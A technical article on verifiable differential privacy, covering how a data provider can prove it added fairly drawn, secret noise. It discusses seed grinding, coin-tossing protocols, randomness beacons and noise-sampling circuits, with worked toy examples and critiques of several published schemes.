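Biswas and Cormode had already defined verifiable differential privacy, using the usual completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. Under their soundness condition, the verifier accepts with at most negligible probability if the provider's output y ≠ M(X, Q), where X is the data and Q the query. Bell and colleagues object that no protocol with a single provider can satisfy this. They say the condition treats the output as deterministic, but M(X, Q) is random, so there is no one correct value for y to equal. They add that the earlier work concentrates on several providers, at least one of them honest, and does not account for the leak that detection causes.

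The conference version of *Interactive Proofs For Differentially Private Counting* (Biswas and Cormode, 2023) had addressed part of this before the criticism appeared. A footnote absent from the January 2023 version explains that y ≠ M(X, Q) means that y comes from a different distribution. Another footnote concedes that with a single server "we cannot protect client privacy" and that the aim there is a reliable output.

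With the clarification, the condition makes sense but is still too strict. If a provider cheats on a random 1% of queries, its answers come from a different distribution, so the verifier would have to reject almost all of them, even though 99% were answered honestly. Bell and colleagues avoid this by requiring detection in proportion to the cheating. The dispute is about what the proofs guarantee. The two protocols work in much the same way, using the verifier's public coins to randomise bits that the provider has already committed to.

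### Why every guarantee needs a limit on computing power

Bell and colleagues promise soundness only against providers with realistic computing power. Biswas and Cormode proved that some such limit is unavoidable, because no protocol for their noisy counts with a fixed number of rounds can be secure against both a provider and a verifier with unlimited computing power.

Their proof starts from an older theorem about two people who toss a coin by exchanging messages. Unless one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, one of the two can cheat so that a supposedly fair coin lands the way they want about 71% of the time. No function is hard to invert for someone with unlimited computing power, so the theorem's limit applies when both people have it. If a protocol could give the provider a secret coin that the verifier can trust to be fair, even when both have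 unlimited power, the provider could reveal the coin and the two would have a fair toss, which the theorem rules out.

Commitments involve the same conflict. Pedersen commitments hide their contents perfectly but bind only a provider with limited computing power. If a commitment had only one possible opening, the provider could never open it to a different value, but a verifier with enough computing power could find the opening by trying every value. The designer has to choose which side gets unconditional protection. Bell and colleagues choose the patients, so even a future computer of any power could not extract the records from the commitments. The verifier's protection depends on the provider being unable to compute discrete logarithms, which means recovering r from 3^r in a very large group.

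A large quantum computer could solve that problem. Repetto and colleagues avoid relying on its difficulty by using a proof system built on hash functions. They have to assume instead that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.

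## Who chooses the random numbers?

A computer usually generates noise from a seed, a short random string that it expands into as many random-looking bits as it needs. A proof can cover the expansion and every step after it, but it can't show that the provider used the first seed it drew rather than drawing several and choosing one.

### If the provider chooses alone

If the provider chooses its own random seed, it can try thousands in private and commit to the one whose noise suits it best. This is called seed grinding. The provider's proof that it generated the noise correctly is still valid, because it followed the agreed recipe with the seed it committed to.

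Grinding for a single noise value takes little computation. A Gaussian draw lands within 0.01 standard deviations of zero about 0.8% of the time, so a provider that tries a thousand seeds has a 99.97% chance of getting at least one such draw. With the 392-coin noise of the previous section, exactly 0 comes up 4% of the time, so finding it takes about 25 tries on average. Making a count of 130 patients come out as 140 takes about 41.

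If one seed sets the noise for ten such counts, all ten noise values are 0 for only about one seed in 90 trillion. For a model with 100,000 weights, the length of the noise vector hardly varies from seed to seed, and the shortest of a million such vectors is only about 1% shorter than average.

*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk that a provider repeats the training with many seeds and publishes the model that performs best. The ε in the proof covers one training run. If the provider compared a hundred models on the patients' data before choosing, the published model may reveal more about the patients than that ε allows.

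### If the verifier chooses alone

A verifier that picks the seed can compute the noise and subtract it. Repetto and colleagues' PAC-privacy system has this weakness when the verifier asks the same question twice. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) raises the same problem for auditors of language models that search many customers' documents.

If the noise came from a public source, anyone could subtract it. Biswas and Cormode conclude that a protocol must combine public random bits, which a verifier can trust, with private ones, which keep the noise secret.

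### Tossing a coin that only the provider sees

Cryptographers have known since the early 1980s how two people who distrust each other can toss a coin by telephone. One commits to a bit, the other announces a bit, and the first then opens the commitment. The result of the toss is the XOR of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The result is fair if at least one person picks a bit fairly and independently of the other's.

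Bell and colleagues change the ending so that the provider never opens its commitment:

1. The provider picks a secret bit and publishes a commitment to it.
2. It proves that the committed value is 0 or 1, without disclosing which.
3. The verifier tosses a coin and sends the result in the open.
4. Both sides convert the commitment into a commitment to the XOR.

The last step works because multiplying Pedersen commitments adds the values they contain, and dividing them subtracts. If the verifier's bit is 0, the XOR equals the provider's bit x, and the commitment stays as it is. If the verifier's bit is 1, the XOR is 1 − x, and both sides can compute a commitment to it by dividing a public commitment to 1 by the provider's commitment.

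In the toy scheme, a commitment to x is the remainder of 2^x · 3^r modulo 23. Suppose the provider picks x = 1 and r = 7, which gives the commitment 4. The verifier sends 1, so the XOR of the two bits is 0. The public commitment to 1 uses r = 0 and is 2. Dividing 2 by 4 modulo 23 gives 12, because 4 · 12 = 48 leaves a remainder of 2, and 12 is a commitment to the XOR. The provider knows that 12 is a commitment to 0 with r = 4, which is −7 modulo 11. The verifier can't tell whether the XOR is 0 or 1, because 12 is also a commitment to 1 with r = 8.

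Four such coins make a small piece of noise, equal to the number of ones minus 2:

| Provider's bit (secret) | r (secret) | Commitment | Verifier's bit | XOR (secret) | New r (secret) | New commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 0 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 13 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 |

Three of the XORs are 1, so the noise is 3 − 2 = 1. The verifier multiplies the four new commitments and gets 18, a commitment to 3. It divides by 2² to subtract the public 2 and gets 16, a commitment to the noise with r = 10. The verifier now has a commitment to a fairly drawn number that it can't see. For 392 coins, the two sides run all the tosses in parallel, with three messages in total.

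Neither the provider nor the verifier can bias a coin, because the provider has to commit to its bit before it sees the verifier's, and the commitment reveals nothing about the provider's bit. The provider learns the noise first and can stop responding if it dislikes the result, but the verifier treats that as a rejection.

The verifier's bits make the coins fair, and the provider's bits keep them secret. A provider that committed to 0 every time would pass every check and add noise with the right distribution, but anyone who knew it did this could subtract the noise. No proof can prevent this, just as no proof can prevent a provider from selling its database.

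Without the proof in step 2, a provider could remove the noise. In arithmetic modulo 11, the number 6 acts as one half, because 6 + 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1. If the provider commits to 6, the coin is 6 when the verifier sends 0, and 1 − 6, which is also 6, when the verifier sends 1. Four of these coins add up to 24, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the noise is 0. The groups used in practice also contain a number that acts as one half, so 392 of these coins would always add up to 196, leaving no noise.

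Biswas and Cormode use the same XOR but generate the public bit differently, because their protocol also covers several servers that distrust one another. In a procedure they call Morra, every participant commits to a random number. After everyone has committed, they all reveal their numbers, and the public bit depends on whether the sum, modulo a large prime, falls in the lower or upper half of the range. The bit is fair if at least one participant picked its number honestly. If anyone refuses to reveal, the others abort.

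### Why a hash can't replace the verifier

So far the verifier has to take part in every toss. If each user of a hospital database ran its own tosses, each would get an answer with different noise, and every answer would use up privacy budget. Bell and colleagues make this objection to secure two-party computation, a general technique that could also mix the two sides' randomness. That technique convinces only the analyst who took part, so the provider can't reuse the answer for anyone else. One answer with one proof that everybody can check would be better.

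The Fiat–Shamir transform makes ordinary proofs non-interactive by replacing the verifier's challenge with a hash of the provider's message. It is insecure for coin tosses. Suppose the verifier's bit is the first bit of a hash of the commitment. A provider that wants the coin to be 0 commits to a bit, computes the hash and XORs the two bits. If the result is 1, it tries again with new commitment randomness r. It needs two tries on average. If the protocol hashes each coin separately, the provider can set all 392 coins, and so choose any noise value, in fewer than 800 tries on average. If the protocol uses a single hash over all the commitments, the provider can still get zero noise in about 25 tries.

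Bell and colleagues prove that this problem affects every certified mechanism in which the verifier only sends random coins. Suppose the provider wants an outcome that an honest run produces with probability 1/p. It runs the honest protocol in private up to C · p times and publishes the first run with that outcome. The total variation distance between its answers and the promised distribution is then at least (1 − 1/C)(1 − 1/p). For zero noise, p is about 25, so with C = 10 the provider needs at most 250 private runs to reach a distance of at least 0.86. If a provider cheated this much in the interactive protocol, the verifier would reject at least 86% of the time. Here the verifier never rejects, because an honest provider could have produced every published run.

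Fiat–Shamir can still handle the proofs that each commitment contains 0 or 1, because searching for a favourable hash is hopeless there. Only one bit per coin has to come from outside the provider. The tosses don't depend on the question, so the provider can finish them before anyone asks. Bell and colleagues propose a public registrar that tosses the coins for all users and sees only commitments. When a question arrives, the provider sends the noisy answer and one opening, which the user can check without sending anything back. Users must trust that the registrar's bits are random.

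### VeriDP's seed

VeriDP, a system for proving that a provider added noise during training, tries to do without an outside source. The provider picks a random string k and computes its seed as

s = k XOR H(Com(k), context),

where H is a hash function, Com(k) is a commitment to k, and the XOR works bit by bit. The context contains an identifier for the training run, the number of the training step, the batch of examples and the commitment to the dataset. The proof shows that the provider derived s in this way and made its noise from s.

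A cheating provider can bias s because it can evaluate H as often as it wants before publishing anything. For each k it tries, it computes Com(k), the hash, the seed and the noise, and it discards k if the noise is inconvenient. The commitment doesn't prevent this, because the provider publishes Com(k) only after finding a k it likes. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that s is unbiased because H behaves like a random function, and the XOR of any k with a uniformly random string is uniformly random. They add that the provider can't change k after fixing Com(k). Both statements are true if the provider chooses k before it computes the hash, which their lemma assumes by taking k as drawn uniformly at random.

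The provider needs to try about 125 values of k to find a single Gaussian draw within 0.01 standard deviations of zero. It can also keep the same k and change only the randomness inside the commitment, which changes Com(k) and therefore the hash. The provider needs a proof only for the seed it keeps, although Abdolmaleki and colleagues write that exploring several seeds requires a full proof for each. For each of the other seeds, it computes the noise and, if it is looking for the most accurate model, trains once.

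VeriDP's formula applies the Fiat–Shamir transform to the coin toss of Bell and colleagues. The string k contains the provider's bits, and a hash replaces the verifier's bits. In Confidential-DPproof, an earlier system, an auditor helps to choose the seed. Abdolmaleki and colleagues object that the randomness there would lose its guarantee if a hash replaced the auditor in this way.

They acknowledge that grinding remains a risk and suggest three extra measures: logging the commitment publicly before training, adding public randomness to the context, and allowing only one proof per training identifier. None of these is enough alone. The public randomness helps only if it appears after the commitment is logged, and their list doesn't specify that order.

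| Measure | What it prevents | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Log Com(k) before training | Replacing k after the log entry | Grind before making the entry, since it can already compute every hash |
| Add public randomness to the context | Grinding before the random value appears | Wait for the value, grind, and then publish Com(k) |
| Allow one proof per training identifier | Publishing two results for the same run | Grind in private, or choose a new identifier |
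| Log Com(k), then add a later random value | Grinding over k | Log many runs and publish only the best |
| The same, with one identifier fixed in advance | Choosing among many runs | Refuse to publish, which the verifier can count as a rejection |

Choosing among many logged runs is a problem outside privacy too. In *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026), a client could start several runs in parallel and use the best one, so the verifier accepts the first result posted after a time it has set. A user of VeriDP could likewise accept only the first training run logged after the provider announced the project.

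### Randomness beacons

A randomness beacon publishes new random numbers on a fixed schedule. Bell and colleagues suggest the one run by NIST, the US standards agency. The beacon releases 512 bits every minute, according to *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*. One release is enough for the 392 coins of a noisy count. The provider might publish its commitments at 12:00:30 and take the verifier's bits from the 12:01 release. Anyone can later look up the release and repeat the check.

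The provider must commit to its bits before the beacon releases its own. If the provider commits at 12:01:30 but still uses the 12:01 release, it can remove the noise without grinding. For 196 of the coins it sets its bit equal to the beacon's, which makes the XOR 0, and for the other 196 it chooses the opposite bit, which makes the XOR 1. The noise is then exactly 0. The verifier therefore needs a trustworthy timestamp on the commitments as well as trustworthy random bits.

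People running public draws have long followed the same rule. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) cites an internet standard for choosing committee members, which fixes the candidate pool before the random inputs exist. Election auditors fix the list of ballots before drawing a sample to check. For audits, the NIST project describes publishing a statement S first and then computing the seed as Hash(S ∥ R), where R is a later beacon value.

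Election auditors can use a public seed to pick ballots, because their choice doesn't need to be secret. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) also uses public, timestamped random bits to set the order in which a company trains on its data. Privacy noise has to stay secret, so the provider must XOR the bits from a public beacon with hidden bits of its own.

A beacon shifts trust to its operator. If the operator told the provider the next value in advance, the provider could choose its noise freely. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* suggests combining several sources by XOR, so that the result is random if at least one of them is. This works only if no operator can see the others' values before choosing its own. Otherwise, the last operator to publish could choose a value that produces any result it wants. To prevent this, the operators could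 all commit to their values before any of them reveals one, as the participants in Morra do.

The random numbers could also come from a blockchain. Each new block of transactions has a hash that nobody can predict, and Abdolmaleki and colleagues name it as an alternative to a beacon. Yeoh and colleagues warn that such hashes may be open to bias. If an accomplice of the provider produces a block and can discard it once when its hash gives unwanted noise, the chance of zero noise on a count rises from 4% to about 8%.

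*High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness* (2026) draws its random bits from market data. It proves a limit on how much an adversary can bias the bits, provided the adversary can't predict the data too well. Yeoh and colleagues propose generating the bits with a quantum computer. Each new block hash determines a set of random quantum circuits, and the operator must post samples from them before a deadline. An ordinary computer could not fake the samples in time, so samples that score well when checked must contain fresh randomness. The protocol runs on today's quantum machines, but checking the samples takes a lot of computation.

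### One seed for many answers

Tossing 392 new coins for every question is a lot of work, so a provider may prefer to fix one secret seed and derive all its noise from that. In *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, the provider publishes a hash of the seed before the queries arrive. It computes the noise for each query from the seed and a public record of the query, which includes the account, a hash of the query text and a timestamp. A proof shows that the provider used the committed seed, without revealing the seed to the auditor.

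Yeoh and colleagues describe a weakness of schemes in which a fixed secret and an input determine the output. Anyone who knows the secret can compute the outputs for many inputs in advance and have an accomplice submit the most favourable one. A provider that derives its noise this way could work out which of a hundred equivalent wordings of a question gives noise near zero, and tell an accomplice to use that wording. The attack works even if the provider and the verifier chose the seed fairly together. If the record includes a timestamp, the provider must also predict or control it, which it can do if it runs the clock.

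The provider can add a random value from a public beacon to each record, as long as the beacon publishes that value after the query is logged. The provider then no longer knows the noise when the query arrives, but with a beacon like NIST's, the user waits up to a minute for an answer.

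## How is a noise sample computed inside a proof?

The provider and the verifier get random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, from joint coin tosses or a seed they choose together. Privacy noise follows a different distribution, in which small values are common and large ones are rare. The provider must convert the bits into noise with that distribution and prove that it did so correctly.

Ordinary software samples Laplace noise of scale 2 by drawing a random number U between 0 and 1, computing −2 · ln(U) and attaching a random sign. If U = 0.3, the noise is about 2.4 or −2.4. A circuit can't compute this formula directly.

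### Why ordinary noise code doesn't fit

A circuit works with whole numbers modulo a prime, so designers represent fractions as fixed-point numbers. With 16 fractional bits, the circuit stores 0.3 as 19,661, which is 0.3 · 2¹⁶ rounded. The product of two such numbers has 32 fractional bits, so the circuit must cut off 16 of them and prove that it did so correctly. It also has no logarithm operation, so it must approximate one with a polynomial or a table.

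Circuits can't branch. *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling* (Munilla Garrido, Babel and Sedlmeir, 2022) presents circuits for surveys in which people randomise their own answers. In one of them, a person tosses a coin and gives the true answer v if it lands on 0, or the result of a second toss if it lands on 1. The circuit computes both cases at once, as (1 − c₁) · v + c₁ · c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the coins. The designer must also fix a maximum number of rounds for each loop in advance, which rules out sampling methods that retry until a draw succeeds.

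Even ordinary software often gets the noise wrong. Floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for fractions, are unevenly spaced, so a noise formula can produce some values and skip others. Suppose it can produce −0.7 but not 0.3. An answer of 129.3 is then possible if the true count is 130 but not if it is 129. Anyone who sees that answer learns whether one particular woman is in the data, however large the noise usually is. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Ilya Mironov demonstrated the problem and other researchers later built several attacks that exploit it.

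The usual remedy is noise that takes only whole-number values. Canonne, Kamath and Steinke showed in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* that a whole-number version of Gaussian noise protects a count almost exactly as well as the continuous version. De Medeiros and colleagues wrote SampCert, a set of programs that draw discrete Laplace and Gaussian noise with exact arithmetic. They proved that the programs produce exactly the right distributions, using more than 12,000 lines of proof in the proof checker Lean. Amazon Web Services uses these programs in its differential privacy offering.

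SampCert shows that a program is correct, but not that a provider ran it. The provider can't directly copy the Gaussian sampling method into a circuit, because the method proposes values and randomly rejects them until it accepts one. *VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) leaves a circuit for this distribution as an open problem.

### Adding up coins

Binomial noise, such as the 392 coins used earlier, avoids these problems. The circuit needs one equation per coin to show that the coin is 0 or 1, and one sum to add the coins. It doesn't round anything, so the noise has exactly the intended distribution.

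The drawback is that the number of coins quadruples whenever ε is halved. If ten questions split a budget of 0.5, each gets ε = 0.05, and a count at that setting needs about 39,000 coins. At ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, it needs about 190 million. Sun and He put the running time of Biswas and Cormode's protocol at more than 30 minutes for one number at that setting. Binomial noise is also wider than it needs to be, about 3.5 times as wide as Laplace noise at ε = 0.5.

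### Building Laplace noise from binary digits

Sun and He designed a circuit for discrete Laplace noise. For a count, the probability of a noise value r is proportional to e^(−ε|r|). Their circuit uses the fact that such a value can be computed as X − Y, where X and Y are independent whole numbers, each 0 or more, whose probabilities fall by a factor of e^ε with each increase of 1.

X is easy to build from its binary digits. At ε = 0.5, the weight of 5 is e^(−5/2), which equals e^(−4/2) · e^(−1/2), the weight of 4 times the weight of 1. Because the weights multiply in this way, the digits of X are independent of one another. The digit worth 2^i is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(ε · 2^i)). The circuit then works as follows:

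1. For each digit, it reads a few fair bits as a whole number.
2. It sets the digit to 1 if that number is below a public threshold.
3. It adds up the digits to get X, and does the same with new bits to get Y.
4. It outputs X − Y.

Sun and He give a procedure for choosing the thresholds that lets ε drift by up to 5%. For a count at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it produces these settings:

| Digit worth | Ideal chance of a 1 | Fair bits | Threshold | Actual chance of a 1 |
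|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 3 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 6 | 17 | 26.6% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 7 | 15 | 11.7% |
| 8 | 1.80% | 9 | 9 | 1.76% |
| 16 | 0.034% | 14 | 5 | 0.031% |

Suppose the fair bits for X give the numbers 2, 40, 9, 300 and 7,000. Only 2 and 9 are below their thresholds, so X = 1 + 4 = 5. If the bits for Y give 6, 11, 90, 200 and 12,000, then Y = 2 and the noise is X − Y = 3.

One draw takes 78 fair bits, compared with 392 for binomial noise, and has a standard deviation of 2.8. Rounding the probabilities raises the true ε to about 0.524. X can't exceed 31, and cutting off the tail above that adds only about 6 · 10⁻⁸ to δ.

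Both sides contribute to a seed, which the provider expands into fair bits, and the circuit has to check this expansion. Sun and He make bit k equal to 1 if the seed plus k has a square root modulo the prime, and 0 otherwise. Modulo 23, for example, a seed of 10 gives the numbers 10, 11 and 12. Only 12 has a square root (9 · 9 = 81, which is 12 modulo 23), so the bits are 0, 0 and 1. To prove that a bit is 0, the provider multiplies the seed plus k by a fixed number that has no square root, such as 5, and shows a square root of the product. For 10, the product is 50, which is 4 modulo 23 and has the square root 2. The circuit needs two short equations per bit.

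In Sun and He's experiments, their circuit was 50 to about 4,000,000 times as fast to prove as Biswas and Cormode's protocol. The gap widens as ε shrinks, because the number of bits grows only with powers of the logarithm of 1/ε. But they estimated, rather than measured, every running time above 10⁷ milliseconds (about 2.8 hours) for the older protocol. The 4,000,000 figure almost certainly comes from such an estimate, since otherwise the new proof would have taken under 2.5 milliseconds.

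### Looking the noise up in a table

Another method works for any discrete distribution. The provider reads 16 random bits as a number from 0 to 65,535, and a public table assigns each number a noise value. For discrete Laplace noise of scale 2, the table assigns 0 to 16,051 of the 65,536 numbers, 1 and −1 to 9,735 each, and 20 and −20 to one each. The proof shows that the provider used the table row for its number.

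This table is too coarse. No random number maps to a noise value beyond 20, so an answer of 150 comes up once in 65,536 times if the true count is 130 and never if it is 129. This makes δ at least 1.5 · 10⁻⁵, more than the promised 10⁻⁵. With 32 random bits, the table reaches 42 and the same problem adds only about 2 · 10⁻¹⁰ to δ.

For wide distributions the table itself becomes a burden, because it has to list every possible value. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) discusses a system by Franzese and colleagues that draws Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 967 from a table of 2¹⁶ entries. Each fractional bit doubles the table, so noise with 16 fractional bits would need 2³² entries, or about 4 billion. (The paper puts the figure at 2²⁴, which doesn't fit its own doubling rule.)

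*Noisette* (Pang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) also uses certified lookup tables, but with a staircase distribution, which gives each value in a run of neighbouring values the same probability. The table then needs only one row per run, and a few extra random bits pick the value within the run.

Using a staircase-shaped noise distribution need not weaken privacy. Suppose one record can change the answer by at most 64, and the noise probability stays constant within each step of 64 values, then falls by a factor of e^ε at the next step away from zero. Adding or removing a record then moves any output by at most one step, so its probability changes by at most a factor of e^ε. In this example, the staircase makes the table 64 times smaller.

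Pang and colleagues say that their optimisation reduces neither privacy nor accuracy, and that their protocols take orders of magnitude less running time and communication than earlier ones. They also cover continuous noise, with an (ε, δ) guarantee that accounts for floating-point rounding. They tested the protocols on averages and on federated learning, in which many parties train a model together without pooling their data.

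### What an imperfect sample costs

Apart from the coin-adding method, all these circuits produce noise that is slightly off. Let M be the ideal mechanism, which satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, and M* the one the circuit implements. Suppose that on every database their outputs are within total variation distance τ, so that the probability of any set S differs by at most τ. For two databases D and D′ that differ in one record,

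Pr[M*(D) ∈ S] ≤ Pr[M(D) ∈ S] + τ

≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ + τ

≤ e^ε · (Pr[M*(D′) ∈ S] + τ) + δ + τ

= e^ε · Pr[M*(D′) ∈ S] + δ + (1 + e^ε)τ.

The implemented mechanism therefore satisfies (ε, δ + (1 + e^ε)τ)-differential privacy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues claim δ + τ for VeriDP, which is too small. For example, discrete Laplace noise at ε = 0.5 is 0 with probability 24.49% and 1 with probability 14.86%, a ratio of exactly e^0.5. Suppose a faulty circuit moves 0.1% of the probability from 1 to 0, so τ = 0.1%. The answer 130 then has probability 24.59% if the true count is 130 and 14.76% if it is 129. Multiplying the second probability by e^0.5 gives about 24.33%, and the first exceeds this by 0.265%. The excess is 2.65τ, or (1 + e^0.5)τ, so δ + τ is not enough and the formula with 1 + e^ε is exact.

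At VeriDP's reported ε of 2.92, the factor 1 + e^ε is about 19.5. At an ε of 20, which AWS allows, the factor is about 485 million, so τ would have to be below about 2 · 10⁻¹⁴ to keep the added δ under 10⁻⁵.

This is also why Sun and He's thresholds can be so coarse. They bound how much the rounding distorts the ratio between neighbouring probabilities and add that bound to ε. Only the missing tail goes into δ. Relying on total variation distance would have required about 21 fair bits for each of the ten digits in the example above, or 210 in all.

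### Gaussian noise from a formula

VeriDP needs Gaussian noise for training and gets it from the Box–Muller transform, a standard formula that turns two uniform numbers into two independent Gaussian ones. The circuit works in fixed-point arithmetic:

1. It expands the seed into two numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1.
2. It computes L = −2 · ln(U₁), using a polynomial of degree 5 for the logarithm.
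3. It computes R = √L, using a polynomial of degree 4.
4. It turns U₂ into an angle θ = 2π · U₂ and looks up its cosine and sine in a table with 256 entries.
5. It outputs R · cos θ and R · sin θ, each multiplied by the required standard deviation.

With exact functions, U₁ = 0.6 and U₂ = 0.1 give R = 1.01 and an angle of 36°, so the two noise samples are 0.82 and 0.59 standard deviations.

Even if the functions are computed exactly, the noise lacks the far tails of a Gaussian. With 16 fractional bits, the format Abdolmaleki and colleagues give as an example, the smallest U₁ above zero is 2⁻¹⁶. R is then at most √(32 · ln 2) ≈ 4.71, so the noise never exceeds 4.71 standard deviations, while an ideal Gaussian does so about 2.5 times in a million. For a single count at ε = 0.5, this minor flaw adds about 8 · 10⁻⁷ to δ.

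The problem is more serious for a model, because τ has to cover the whole noise vector. The smallest network that Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained has 101,770 weights. An ideal noise vector of that length has at least one value beyond 4.71 about 22% of the time, so τ is at least 0.22 for every update, and the formula above no longer gives any guarantee.

Their implementation uses 24 fractional bits, which raises the limit to 5.77 if U₁ uses all of them. Even then, τ is at least 0.0008 per update, far above a δ of 10⁻⁵. The actual leak from the missing tails is probably much smaller than this worst-case bound, but it needs a separate calculation. Abdolmaleki and colleagues multiply the error by the number of training steps but not by the number of weights.

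The polynomial for the logarithm can make the tails shorter still. As U₁ approaches 0, ln(U₁) falls without limit, but a polynomial stays finite. The standard degree-5 Chebyshev approximation over the whole range from 0 to 1 never goes below

−2 ln 2 − 2 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ −5.95,

whereas the true logarithm of 2⁻¹⁶ is −11.09. The noise could then never exceed about 3.45 standard deviations, which an ideal Gaussian does once in about 1,800 draws. The same polynomial is also inaccurate in the middle of the range, where it gives −0.89 for ln(0.5) instead of −0.69.

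A circuit can avoid this by writing U₁ as m/2^k, with m between 1/2 and 1. It then applies the polynomial only to m and subtracts k · ln 2 from the result. Abdolmaleki and colleagues don't mention this step when describing their implementation, though they mention piecewise approximations as a design option.

They argue that τ is tiny because each noise value is within a tiny error of an ideal Gaussian one, but this doesn't follow. If a provider rounds its noise to one decimal place, no value moves by more than 0.05. But if it then adds the noise to an exact answer of 12.34, any positive result has a 4 in the second decimal place, which gives away part of the answer.

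The angle table could cause a leak of this kind. Its 256 entries are about 1.4° apart, and if the circuit doesn't interpolate between them, every pair of noise values points in one of only 256 directions. The published design allows interpolation, but the description of the implementation mentions only picking an entry and reading its value.

Suppose two numbers in an update are 10 and 20 without a woman's record, and 11 and 20 with it, measured in standard deviations of the noise. For U₂ = 0.1 the circuit uses the nearest of its 256 directions, 36.56°, and the provider releases 10.812 and 20.602. Someone who knows all the other records can subtract each candidate pair from the release. Subtracting 10 and 20 leaves a pair at 36.56°, which is one of the 256 directions. Subtracting 11 and 20 leaves a pair at about 107.3°, which isn't, so the woman is not in the data. Larger noise wouldn't help,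 because scaling a pair doesn't change its direction. Differential privacy is supposed to protect her even against someone who knows every other record, and here it would fail almost every time.

The proof would still be valid, because the provider followed the circuit exactly. A better sampler seems practical, since noise generation took only about 3% of VeriDP's proving time.

### Choosing a median

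Adding noise works badly for some answers. If five patients are aged 30, 30, 30, 80 and 80, the median is 30, but changing one 30 to 80 makes it 80. Noise large enough to hide a jump of 50 years would make the answer useless. Noise also can't be added to an answer that isn't a number, such as the most common diagnosis.

The exponential mechanism instead picks one answer at random from a list of candidates, with better candidates more likely. For a median, the provider counts the records below each candidate and measures how far that count is from half the records. A candidate at distance d gets a weight of e^(−εd/2), and its probability is its weight divided by the total weight. Changing one record changes each distance by at most 1. This changes each candidate's weight by at most a factor of e^(ε/2), and the total weight by at most the same factor, so each candidate's probability changes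 by at most a factor of e^ε.

Kwon and Fan (2025), in *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation*, built a circuit for this:

1. It compares every candidate with every record to find the distances.
2. It subtracts the smallest distance from all of them, so that the best candidate has distance 0.
3. It looks up a whole-number weight for each distance in a table with 128 entries.
4. It computes running totals of the weights, takes a random number below the final total, and outputs the first candidate whose running total exceeds that number.

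If candidates 40, 41 and 42 have weights 5, 6 and 4, the random number is between 0 and 14. A number from 0 to 4 gives 40, 5 to 10 gives 41, and 11 to 14 gives 42.

Kwon and Fan build the table of weights from its last entry upwards. At ε = 0.5 the last entry is 4, and each earlier entry is the next one multiplied by e^0.25 ≈ 1.284 and rounded down, which gives 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 and so on. Rounding down keeps neighbouring entries within the allowed factor of each other, so it reduces accuracy somewhat but doesn't weaken privacy. The last entry has to be at least 4, since 3 · 1.284 rounds down to 3 again and the entries would never grow.

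Candidates too far from the middle to be in the table also need a weight. Kwon and Fan offer two choices. A weight of 0 means these candidates are never selected, but adds about 2 · 10⁻¹⁴ to δ at ε = 0.5. A weight of 4 avoids that increase but leaves a tiny chance of a wildly wrong median.

Each data subject contributes a secret number, and the random number is the sum of these, reduced to the right range. Kwon and Fan assume that no data subject colludes with the provider. The reduction makes the draw very slightly uneven, and Kwon and Fan account for an error of size τ by adding 2τ to δ. The added term should again be (1 + e^ε)τ, but here τ is so small that the difference doesn't matter.

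With 100 candidates, proving took about 18 seconds for 1,000 records and 259 seconds for 7,000, and verification took less than 0.3 seconds. Most of the growth comes from the first step, which needs 700,000 comparisons for 7,000 records.

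## How is a noisy database answer proved?

For a simple count, the provider can prove the whole noisy answer with commitments and coin tosses, without a general-purpose circuit. Suppose the provider holds the incomes of 1,000 people, and a researcher asks how many earn $50,000 or more. The true count is 412, and the provider has promised ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

### One count from start to finish

The total can reach 1,392, which is too large for the toy group used so far. This example uses a larger group, where a commitment to x is the remainder when 4^x · 9^r is divided by 2,879, and exponents wrap around at 1,439.

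1. Before the question arrives, the provider commits to a 1 for each person who earns $50,000 or more and to a 0 for everyone else. It proves that each commitment contains 0 or 1. A person with x = 1 and r = 5 gets the commitment 118.
2. The provider and the verifier toss 392 coins that only the provider sees. Of these, 203 come up 1, so the noise is 203 − 196 = 7.
3. The verifier multiplies the 1,000 row commitments and gets 166. The provider knows that 166 contains 412, with r = 871.
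4. The verifier multiplies the 392 coin commitments and gets 108. It divides by 4^196 to subtract the public 196 and gets 475. The provider knows that 475 contains 7, with r = 305.
5. The verifier multiplies 166 by 475 and gets 1,117, a commitment to the noisy count.
6. The provider publishes 419 and the combined r, which is 871 + 305 = 1,176. The verifier checks that 4^419 · 9^1176 also leaves 1,117.

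The verifier learns that the noisy count is 419, but not whether the true count was 412 with noise of 7 or 405 with noise of 14. Since the verifier multiplies all 1,000 row commitments itself, the provider can't leave anyone out after committing.

When the verifier's bit is 1, a coin's r becomes −r, so an implementer must flip its sign before adding it to the combined r. The formula in Biswas and Cormode's January 2023 preprint adds every r unchanged, so an honest provider that followed it literally would fail the final check.

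The 392 coins come from the formula of Bell and colleagues. The lemma in Biswas and Cormode's preprint asks for far more, 100 ln(2/δ)/ε². For δ = 10⁻⁵ the two give:

| ε | Coins, Bell and colleagues | Standard deviation of their noise | Coins, Biswas and Cormode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 4.9 | 1,221 |
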